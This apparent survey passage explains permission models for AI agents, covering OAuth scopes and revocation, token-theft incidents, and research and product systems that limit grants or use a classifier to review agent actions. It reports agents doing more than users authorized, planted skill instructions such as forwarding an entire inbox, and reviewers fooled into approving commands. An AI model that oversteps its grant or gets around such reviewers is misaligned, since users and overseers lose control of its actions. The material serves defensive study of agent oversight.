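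The host must also name the MCP server it wants the token for, and each MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A token for the shared files therefore won't work on the payroll system, even if the same company runs both.

Suppose the agent has `files:read` and tries to save a document. The server should refuse with the error `insufficient_scope` and name the scope it needs, `files:write`. The host then asks the user to authorize a new token that covers the new scope and all the earlier ones. If *S*₀ is the first set of scopes and *C*₁ to *C*ₖ are the sets named in later refusals, the host ends up requesting:

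*S*ₖ = *S*₀ ∪ *C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₖ

Combining the scopes lets the agent keep reading files, which a token with only `files:write` would not allow. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, connects the rule to long-running tasks that need more privileges as new information comes in. But the set of scopes can only grow, because the procedure has no step for giving one back. An agent that needed to save one document in March can still change files in June if the consent is still in force.

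The specification calls this procedure "step-up authorization", which is easy to confuse with step-up authentication. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, illustrates the difference with an agent that tries to delete a database. The user granted administrator access three hours earlier, when connecting the server. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the deletion goes ahead. The protocol has no standard way for the server to require confirmation that the user is still there first. The host program may still show its own prompt, but the server can't rely on that.

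Hosts have also been uneven in supporting requests for more scopes. In February 2026, a Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that when a tool needed another scope, the editor offered no way to grant it during the session. The user had to log out and consent again. Developers who expect this problem have a reason to request every scope at the start, which defeats the purpose of requesting scopes only when they are needed.

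### Withdrawing one permission and keeping the other

A connected account thus has two permissions in front of it: the user's consent, which the provider keeps, and the tool setting in the host program. Suppose a tool call *c* needs the scopes *N*(*c*), and the token carries the scopes *S*. The call goes through without a prompt only if:

*host*(*c*) = allow, and *N*(*c*) ⊆ *S*

The host can distinguish drafting a message from sending it if the connector offers them as separate tools, but its permission setting applies only in that host. The provider's check applies to any software that presents the token, but it can't distinguish between actions that the same scope allows. Neither check establishes whether the call is part of the job the user had in mind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out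 that a valid token doesn't prove that the user delegated the particular action an agent is requesting. It argues for authorizing each tool call separately instead of trusting a broad credential from the start.

Either permission is enough to stop the agent in the ordinary course of things, so a user who has withdrawn one may think the matter is settled. What remains depends on which one it was:

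| What the user does | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the email tool in the host program | This agent's use of the tool | The token, with all its scopes |
| Removes the host from the Google account | The host's access to the mailbox | The host's tool settings, if it saves them |
| Signs out of Google in the browser | The browser session | The token |
| Changes the Google password | Refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes | Refresh tokens for other Google services |

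Blocking the tool leaves the host with a working token, which a thief could use without going through the host's settings. Removing the consent can leave a saved "Always allow" in place, and it may take effect again if the user reconnects the account months later. A user who has time for only one step should remove the consent, because the provider enforces the removal against everyone, including a thief.

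Signing out doesn't end a connected app's access. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the browser session and the refresh token have separate lifetimes. Changing the password doesn't end the app's access either, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It says the victim has to remove the app in the account's security settings. Google's documentation, as quoted on HackMD, makes an exception for Gmail: a refresh token that includes Gmail scopes can stop working when the user changes their password. Removing the app works in either case, so the FBI's advice is the better habit.

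### The misuse of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an intruder used tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and some had also connected it to Google mailboxes.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the incident, dates the misuse from August 8 to at least August 18. The intruder queried users, sales opportunities and support cases in the connected Salesforce accounts, exported large amounts of data, and searched it for passwords and access keys. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports hundreds of affected customers, and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations in Massive Salesforce Data*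 puts the number at up to 700. The tokens allowed both lookups and bulk exports. A sales chatbot presumably needs to look up some of these records, but it is hard to see why it would need to export them in bulk.

On August 20, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Revoking them centrally ended hundreds of connections without waiting for each customer to act. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that in a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their old tokens, but did not indicate that the tokens had been stolen.

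Access to the mailboxes took longer to revoke. On August 9, the intruder used tokens for Drift's email feature to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on August 28 and revoked the tokens in response, about 19 days after the intruder had used them. The tokens gave access only to mailboxes specifically connected to Drift, not to others at the same company.

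Context AI's Office Suite let AI agents act in users' other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, but its Google settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access. In March 2026, an intruder probably obtained the tokens of some Office Suite users, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's account and eventually read settings that some customers had stored with Vercel, which can include passwords and access keys.

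Context AI shut down the product's servers after discovering the break-in, but learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken tokens as well. Closing an app's servers doesn't revoke the access its users granted through Google. Vercel therefore published the app's identifier and urged account owners and company administrators to check for it immediately.

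## Grants limited by argument, task or time

When a user picks "Always allow" for a file-search tool, the host program stops asking about that tool, whether the agent searches one project folder or the whole disk. The saved approval contains only the tool's name, not the arguments, which are the details an agent supplies with each call, such as the folder to search or the recipient of an email.

Coding agents check arguments for their built-in tools, as with the rule for `npm test *`. For MCP tools, however, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Cursor fall back on approving the whole tool. Some hosts can limit such an approval to one project, but this only restricts where the agent must be working when it calls the tool, so the tool can still search folders outside the project.

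Researchers have proposed narrower grants. Some limit the arguments an agent can pass to a tool, some have permissions derived from the task, and some end when part of the task is finished.

### How ConLeash describes a call

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its MCP tools and describes every call in four parts:

| Part | What it records | Possible values |
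|---|---|---|
| Input scope | Where the data comes from | One file, its folder, the whole computer, or a network |
| Destination | Where the data goes | The agent's own working context, the computer, an internal network or the internet |
| Sensitivity | Whether the data is private | Ordinary or sensitive |
| Effects | What the call does | Read, write, delete, run code or start another program |

An approval sets a boundary on all four parts. Write a new call as *c* = (*i*, *o*, *s*, *E*), for its input scope, destination, sensitivity and effects, and an approved boundary as *b* = (*i*′, *o*′, *s*′, *E*′). The call lies inside the boundary if:

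*i* ⊑ *i*′ and *o* ⊑ *o*′ and *s* ⊆ *s*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

The sign ⊑ means "is the same as or lies within". A file lies within its folder, and the folder lies within the computer. All four conditions must hold, so a user who approves a wider folder hasn't also approved deleting the files in it. Two folders can fit the same general description, so ConLeash can also store a path pattern such as `/project/src/*`, which doesn't cover `/project/secrets/`.

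ConLeash runs any call inside an approved boundary and prompts the user about any other. The prompt offers boundaries of several sizes. If the agent tries to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user can approve that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. When several saved rules cover a call, the narrowest ones apply. If those conflict, ConLeash prompts the user.

Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, and these override every approval. A language model turns each prohibition into a formal rule and, in a separate request, writes test cases for it. If the rule fails them, ConLeash has it rewritten.

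### Emailing a brochure

In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. At the start, the user also tells the agent never to send files from outside `/project/` to external recipients.

Suppose an agent first asks to email a customer a brochure. A prompt for the whole tool would offer a standing approval for every future email with any attachment. ConLeash instead lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and to whom it may send them, and saves both limits together.

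The agent then wants to search for prices. The user approves reading within `/project/sales/`. This is how ConLeash would treat some later calls:

| Later call | What lies outside the approved search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search `/project/sales/` again | Nothing | Runs |
| Search `/home/` | The input scope | Asks |
| Read a file of passwords in `/project/sales/` | The sensitivity | Asks |
| Email an archive of a private file from `/home/` | All four parts | Blocked by the user's prohibition |

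If both tools were set to "Always allow", the search of `/home/` and the last email would run without a prompt. The archive is a harder case because compressing a file changes its name and contents. ConLeash carries the "sensitive" label from the original file to the archive, so the prohibition still applies.

### How well the boundaries worked

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces, each a sequence of tool calls with the correct decision for each call. A language model wrote the sequences for 13 real MCP servers, including Gmail and Slack, and the researchers reviewed the sequences. ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls it should have stopped or asked about.

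It caught every call that crossed an approved boundary. The calls it missed broke plain-language prohibitions that its rules couldn't express. For example, enforcing "never add external attendees to calendar events" requires knowing which email domains belong to the company.

The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the high scores show that a model can label calls consistently enough for the method to work. They do not show that the boundaries match what users would want.

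The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions of six developers at two companies using GitHub Copilot with MCP tools. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls crossed a boundary. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%), while "Always allow" for a tool caught none, as its design guarantees. In one session, the agent worked in one project and later deleted a folder in another.

That deletion warranted a prompt, but the developers might have approved many of the other crossings without hesitation. Asking about all 291 crossings would mean about 6 prompts in an average session of 29 calls, which is enough to tire someone who runs several sessions a day.

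The weak point is the labels, which a language model assigns before an ordinary program compares them with the saved boundaries. A wrong label can cause a needless prompt for a harmless call or let a risky call run. ConLeash got every call right in 82.6% of traces that involved several servers, compared with 96.1% of those with a single server.

Labeling is also slow. It takes 4.69 seconds per call, which adds more than two minutes to a session of 29 calls, whereas the comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues suggest preparing labels in advance and reusing them.

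### What 16 people did with the extra choices

Li and colleagues also compared ConLeash with ordinary tool approvals in a study of 16 people. Before the study, 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to make the prompts stop. Each person handled prompts from six recorded tasks, three with each design.

With ConLeash, 46.3% of participants' decisions were lasting approvals within a boundary. With ordinary prompts, 13.3% were lasting approvals, and those covered the whole tool. ConLeash ran 41.9% of calls without a new prompt because earlier approvals covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

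Participants rated ConLeash's prompts as less disruptive (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and easier to answer quickly (also 4 against 3), even though they contain more to read. One likely reason is that the options named the folders and recipients, so people had less to work out.

These results come from one-hour video sessions with a researcher watching, where people probably read more carefully than they do at work. The files in the recorded tasks weren't the participants' own. Participants gave lasting approvals more than three times as often with ConLeash, so making each grant narrower may lead people to create more grants. Whether the agent ends up with less access depends on how often people pick the broadest option.

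In three further tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos", which leaves unclear where the photos are and whether looking at them counts as touching them.

ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". A user who approves a folder for one afternoon's work needs another way to end the permission.

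### Session approvals that keep their limits

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a session limit to grants that already have other limits. The system controls skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that people download to teach an agent a particular job. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs and any limits on them, such as writing files only in the current project.

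For a sensitive action, SkillGuard lets the user choose "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". If the user chooses "Allow this session", SkillGuard copies the original limits into the new grant, so the permission lasts longer but doesn't become broader. For example, a skill that may write only in the project can keep doing so without further prompts during the session, but it still can't write in the user's home folder.

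Shell commands need an extra check because one command can start a script that does many things. SkillGuard has a small read-only agent examine the command and any scripts it refers to, then checks the permissions they would need against the skill's permission list. In one test, someone had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, and the backup script sent the document to an outside server. The skill's list didn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

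Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills containing harmful instructions in three coding agents. When the instructions blended in with the skill's ordinary steps, the agents carried them out in 53 of 150 runs without SkillGuard and 31 with it. When the instructions were obvious, SkillGuard reduced the number from 55 to 27.

The researchers automatically approved every request that a skill had declared, with no users answering prompts, so the tests didn't measure how people would use the session option. A careful user might have stopped more of the attacks than automatic approval did, but a tired one would have stopped about as many.

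Some of the remaining attacks used only permissions that the skill needed for its ordinary work. One altered email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill's permission list allowed this because its job was to send email. A limit on recipients, like the one in the brochure example, could have stopped the forwarding.

SkillGuard also interfered with some legitimate work. The agents completed 108 of 124 tasks without it and 100 with it, and all 8 lost tasks were in Codex. They also used about 25% more tokens with SkillGuard. Tokens are the units of text that models process and vendors charge for.

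### Permissions computed from the task

A skill's permission list stays the same whatever the user asks for. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Its example is a skill that collects details about the user's computer and sends a report to a server. This is legitimate if the user asked for both, but excessive if the user only wanted some code analyzed.

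Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that reads the task before the agent starts and works out which permissions it needs. Suppose an employee in department *d* gives an agent task *t*. If *R*(*d*) is everything the department may use and *C*(*t*) is what a small language model predicts the task needs, the agent can get at most:

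*R*(*d*) ∩ *C*(*t*)

Fixed rules then remove one permission from certain risky pairs. For example, an agent that can read the company database generally can't also make web requests, except in the data department, whose work requires both.

Noyan used 600 invented tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. The model learned from 500 tasks, and the other 100 served as the test. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight from 1 to 3 and measured how much of the total each method took away, compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions:

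| Method | Weighted access removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limit only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task prediction only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Predicting permissions from the task removes far more access than limiting them by department. But the middle column also counts permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Combining the two methods raised the score by 0.2 points only because the department limit removed needed permissions from two more tasks. The rules about risky pairs removed nothing further because the model never predicted a prohibited pair.

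Before running the tests, Noyan set two conditions for using the system in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that the task requires, should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested as an alternative to the small model, came close to meeting the first, with 11% of tasks losing a needed permission, but its precision was only 0.842.

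A missing permission delays an agent longer when nobody is there to grant it. An employee at a desk could answer one extra prompt in every fifth task, but an agent working unattended overnight would stop and wait until morning.

All the test tasks were also harmless. The system benefits from deciding what to grant before the agent opens any web page or email that might mislead it. But if an attacker can alter the task description, the model may grant whatever the altered version seems to need.

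Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions this broad, and suggests splitting database access by how sensitive the data is. A task that needs a list of products and one that needs customer records both require the same permission, so a better model wouldn't solve the problem. Predicting permissions from the task therefore works best if the permissions are already narrow.

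Leaving the choice to the agent would be simpler, but the agent may use more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of the 11 agents picked a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases, even though a more limited tool would have worked.

In *AC4A* (2026), the user describes the access in ordinary words, such as letting the agent see July's appointments, and a language model turns the description into a formal permission, which the user can review and edit before it takes effect. This review catches some mistakes, but the user has to know what the task will require, which is often unclear at the start.

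### Permissions that end with a subtask

Agents often discover which permissions they need as they work. A developer may ask for a change to one file, and the agent may find that a second must change too. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a system called PORTICO that starts an agent with few permissions, adds more when the work requires them, and removes the additions when that part of the work is done.

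PORTICO follows a contract that someone writes before the task begins. The contract lists the files the agent can use from the start, the extra files it may request, and the events that end each extra permission. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and pass it on to `src/serialization.py`, which converts data for storage or sending:

| What happens | PORTICO's response | Can the agent use `serialization.py`? |
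|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Opens the API file and its tests | No |
| The agent tries to read notes about packaging | Refuses, because the notes aren't in the contract | No |
| The agent requests `serialization.py` | Grants temporary access | Yes |
| The agent edits the file | Allows the edit | Yes |
| The tests pass | Ends the temporary access | No |
| The agent tries to use the old access again | Refuses | No |

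Each temporary permission has its own identifier, which the agent must supply when it uses the file. If *V*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at step *t*, and permission *a* closes at step *c*, then:

*a* ∉ *V*ₜ for every *t* ≥ *c*

The agent can regain access to the same file only through a new grant after a new event, such as a person's approval. Model output claiming that the file is still needed can't extend a permission, nor can output claiming that the work is finished end one. PORTICO relies on events it can detect itself, such as the result of a test it ran.

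An OAuth access token expires at a set time whether or not the work is finished, while a permission tied to an event can last ten minutes or three hours, depending on the work.

PORTICO can't erase what the model has already read. After the permission closes, the file's contents may still be in the conversation, and the agent could repeat them in a later message.

### What closing permissions cost

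Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with other ways of controlling the same agent in 37 coding tasks, each run five times. The agent completed 21% of the runs with only its small starting set of permissions, 87% with PORTICO's temporary grants, and 97% with an ordinary fixed allowlist. The temporary grants allowed most of the work that the starting set had prevented, but 19 more runs failed than with the allowlist.

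In a separate set of 17 scenarios that included tempting but forbidden files and commands, the agent broke the contract in 82% of runs with the allowlist and in none with PORTICO. The same contract set PORTICO's rules and was used to score the runs, so the absence of violations shows that PORTICO enforced its rules correctly, but not that someone else would write an equally good contract.

To measure the effect of closing permissions, Santos-Grueiro ran a second version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. Both versions completed all 10 runs, so closing the permission didn't stop the agent from finishing these tasks. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other version allowed all 10. That difference follows from the two designs and doesn't measure how often agents reuse old permissions in practice.

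Closing permissions did cause failures in another set of 42 tests, based on real software projects. The agents succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some contracts ended a permission too early or had no way to grant it again, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for it. Leaving permissions open avoids these failures but lets the agent keep access it may never need again.

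Someone also has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. Software projects have convenient events for ending a permission, such as a test passing or failing. It is harder to name an event that ends holiday planning, because the user may reopen a settled question a week later.

### Changing a grant afterwards

If a contract or a prompt gives an agent too much access, the user needs a way to correct the mistake. Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's review clearly provide one. With two of the six, ISOLATEGPT and MiniScope, a user who notices a mistake during a long session can't correct it until the session ends.

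AirGapAgent, which is meant to keep agents from passing on personal data, is one of the two proposals that learn from a user's answers without a way to undo what they learned. If a user once lets such a system share a phone number with a delivery company, it may apply that answer in situations the user never considered. ConLeash also turns one answer into a broader rule, but the user sees the possible rules and picks one. Even a rule the user has seen can be wrong later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a test of a permission assistant called Janus with simulated users, in which a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit the next.

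Michael and Roesner link the gap to researchers' priorities. Of the 21 proposals, 12 try to reduce the user's effort, 11 define permissions in a formal language, and 12 enforce them without depending on a model's judgment, but none does all three. The commercial agents they tested do worse on these points but generally let users change permissions later.

Removing a permission doesn't always end the access it gave. In AC4A, one of the six proposals that allow changes, permissions can overlap. Suppose a user lets an agent read the October calendar and later lets it read the calendar for the whole year. If the user then removes the October permission, the agent can still read October. Users have to notice such overlaps themselves. A settings page could avoid the problem by showing what access would remain after each removal.

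### Stopping work that has already started

Revoking a permission is hardest when the agent has passed work to other software. Suppose an agent is inviting customers to an event. It has queued half the invitations in a mail service for 9 a.m. and given the other half to a second agent. At 8 a.m., the user notices a mistake and withdraws the permission to send.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that none of the obvious steps is sure to stop the invitations. Canceling the task only asks the software to stop, and the request may arrive too late. Quitting the agent's program doesn't stop the queue or the second agent. Revoking the token prevents new requests that use it, but the mail service may not check the token again before sending messages it has already accepted.

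*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger when someone shuts down a supervising agent and the agents it started keep running unnoticed. It recommends giving each agent less access than the agent that assigned its work, and rechecking permissions at every sensitive action, especially after a delay or a handover. Under that rule, the mail service would check at 9 a.m. and find that the user had withdrawn permission. The check has to come immediately before the action because otherwise, Santos-Grueiro notes, PORTICO would block only new requests, and a call it had already approved could still go through.

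Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for confirming that a revocation has fully taken effect:

1. The system records that the permission has ended and issues no new permissions based on it.
2. Every service involved starts refusing actions that depend on the old permission.
3. Each service accounts for the work it holds. It must have stopped the work, completed it before the refusals began, or moved it to another valid permission.
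4. The system matches everything that one service sent against what another received, so that no job gets lost on the way.

The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown". If a service doesn't respond, the result stays "unknown", however long the system waits. Many programs instead assume success after a minute or two without a response, and a user who sees "canceled" is unlikely to check the queue.

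In Zhu and Wang's simulated tests, a previously scheduled action still ran when the system only canceled the task, and also when it ended the permission without telling the services to refuse old work. The action failed once the services were refusing it. The tests used no real mail or cloud services, and the procedure works only if each service can refuse old work and report what it holds. If a service can do neither, the user can't get a "stopped" result for any job that passed through it.

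Stopping too much is also a risk, because one agent may work for several people. Say the second agent has permission to send email from both the sales team and the support team, and the sales team withdraws. *VERA* (2026) defines exactly what the agent should lose. Let *G* be the network of who has given permission to whom, *e* the link that someone removes, and *reach* the set of permissions that can still be traced back to a valid source. The permissions to remove are:

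*reach*(*G*) \ *reach*(*G* \ {*e*})

Removing a link revokes only the permissions that have no other source. The second agent keeps its permission to send email for the support team because that permission has another source. Shutting down everything below the removed link would end this permission too. A shutdown that covers only one company's systems could miss agents that another company runs.

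Zhu and Wang would let a job that the agent began for the sales team continue only if the support team's permission covers exactly that job and the system makes a new decision to allow it. Without these conditions, the agent could use the support team's permission to finish the sales team's mailing.

Revoking a grant can't recall an invitation that a customer has already read. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires a record of the actions completed before the revocation and of any agents that the system couldn't reach. The user would then at least know which customers need a correction.

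## When software answers the prompt

In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it approves the command and lets a second model review later tool calls in that session and decide whether they may run. Unlike the "don't ask again" option, which names what it allows, such as `npm test *`, this option doesn't name any commands. Anthropic leaves it out when one of the user's own ask rules caused the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt. The user can return to manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab.

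OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Researchers have tried a different method, which predicts a user's answer from their earlier answers.

### Which calls reach the classifier

Anthropic calls its reviewing model the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code takes each tool call through these steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. It applies the stored deny, ask and allow rules.
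2. It runs read-only actions and most edits inside the project without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

While a session is in auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as `python *`, so they don't apply in step 1. Otherwise, the riskiest commands would bypass the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, so the classifier doesn't check the commands they cover, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through. Users can choose to send almost all shell commands to the classifier instead, but then they have to wait for each decision.

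Suppose a developer has allow rules for `npm test` and `python *` and an ask rule for `git push *`:

| Call in auto mode | Who decides | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Nobody reviews it | Runs |
| `npm test` | The allow rule | Runs |
| `python fix.py` | The classifier | Depends on what the script does |
| `git push` | The user, because of the ask rule | Prompt |
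| `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes to the code | The classifier | Blocked unless the user asked for it |
| A command to delete the home folder | The user | Prompt, which becomes a refusal after two minutes |

Auto mode also has its own persistent grant. The first time Claude uses its file tools to read something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user. Choosing "Yes, and keep allowing any reads outside the working directories" permanently ends these prompts. A user who picks it to let Claude see one file has approved reading nearly every other file their account can open. Choosing "Yes, but ask again next time" allows the one read and doesn't save a permission.

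### What the classifier reads and decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It removes the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them.

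This makes some decisions harder. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

The classifier reviews an action in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The classifier blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

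Its criteria are written in ordinary sentences and fall into four groups. Let *H* mean that an action breaks a hard limit, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside server, and *S* that it breaks a soft limit, such as the one on force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. Let *A* mean that a listed exception applies, and *U* that the user explicitly asked for this exact action. The classifier should block the action if:

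*H* or (*S* and not *A* and not *U*)

"Clean up the repo" doesn't count as asking for a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets a reason, which in most sessions is only the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user approves that prompt, auto mode resumes, so an approval that appears to cover only one action also lets the software answer later prompts.

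### How often the classifier is wrong

In the March account, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also gave the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 from real sessions) | 6.6% | 17% |
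| Attempts to send out private data missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorized. The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. These account for about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate in the middle row. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The tests used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default classifier is now Sonnet 5.

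In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. It counted "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push, or counted one earlier approval as covering a later action. An overly broad saved rule also applies one approval to actions the user never considered.

Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which puts the rate at 97%, offers better evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both missed 110 of them. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in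 a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a study environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The result supports auto mode as a replacement for hurried approval, but Anthropic wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

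Some harm can't be detected from the classifier's input. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file called the Makefile. If the agent didn't write the Makefile, the file's contents may appear in the conversation only as a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

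The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container, has a model review the changes, and undoes them if the model rejects them. When a tool hid the harmful step, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Claude Code's auto mode was one of the six, but the test used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so it didn't measure the version that Claude Code users have.

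### Limits the user states in conversation

Typing "feel free to run the tests" has no effect on the permission check in manual mode, but in auto mode the classifier takes the user's messages into account. If the user tells Claude not to push code, or to wait for their review before deploying it, the classifier blocks those actions, even when it would normally allow them. The limit holds until the user lifts it in a later message, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened.

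Claude Code doesn't save this limit as a rule. The classifier finds it by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, the program may shorten the conversation to make room, and if that removes the user's message, the limit can be lost. Anthropic therefore advises adding a deny rule when a limit must hold. The limit carries over to a new session only if someone has written it where the agent will read it again, such as `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that the classifier also reads.

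Users can also give permission in conversation. To clear a block on a force push, they have to name the branch, because "you can force-push" is too general. The approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it is standing. Some blocks, including the hard limit on sending out private data, stay in place whatever the user says.

Many instructions can't be turned into deny rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny (2026)*, a study of security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files, gives the example of "never commit secrets", which no permission pattern can enforce because none inspects what a file contains. By an automated count, Claude Code's built-in controls could express 16.6% of the security rules, and human reviewers' labels suggested a lower share. A model that reads such an instruction can try to follow it, though it may misapply it.

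### How Auto-review works in Codex

Auto-review leaves most cases to the sandbox, where Codex runs commands without review. The reviewing model handles requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as running a command outside it, reaching a blocked network address or editing files elsewhere. It also reviews some connector calls and visits to new websites. Prompts about operating desktop applications still go to the user.

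Turning on the feature is a standing authorization, because the user allows later actions to cross the sandbox's boundary without being asked again. OpenAI instead describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox itself.

The reviewing model receives more context than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's messages and relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The extra context may help it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to whatever a web page or file contains. When Anthropic gave its classifier this extra context, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

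After a refusal, Codex instructs the agent not to try to get the same result another way. The agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. The agent's current turn stops after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

The user can approve a refused action with the command `/approve`, which lists recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry. This makes it narrower than an ordinary one-time approval, which normally lets the action proceed without further review.

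*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. In manual mode, the other 720 would all have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

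Whether a reviewer that approves 99% of requests is any good depends on which ones it refuses. In tests with invented cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it can't monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

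### Predicting a user's answer

Both products check whether an action fits the user's request and a general policy. Neither is designed to learn individual preferences, such as whether someone shares their travel dates freely or wants to be asked first. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict such preferences in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

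In one study, researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For tasks such as booking a trip, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool. They could always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

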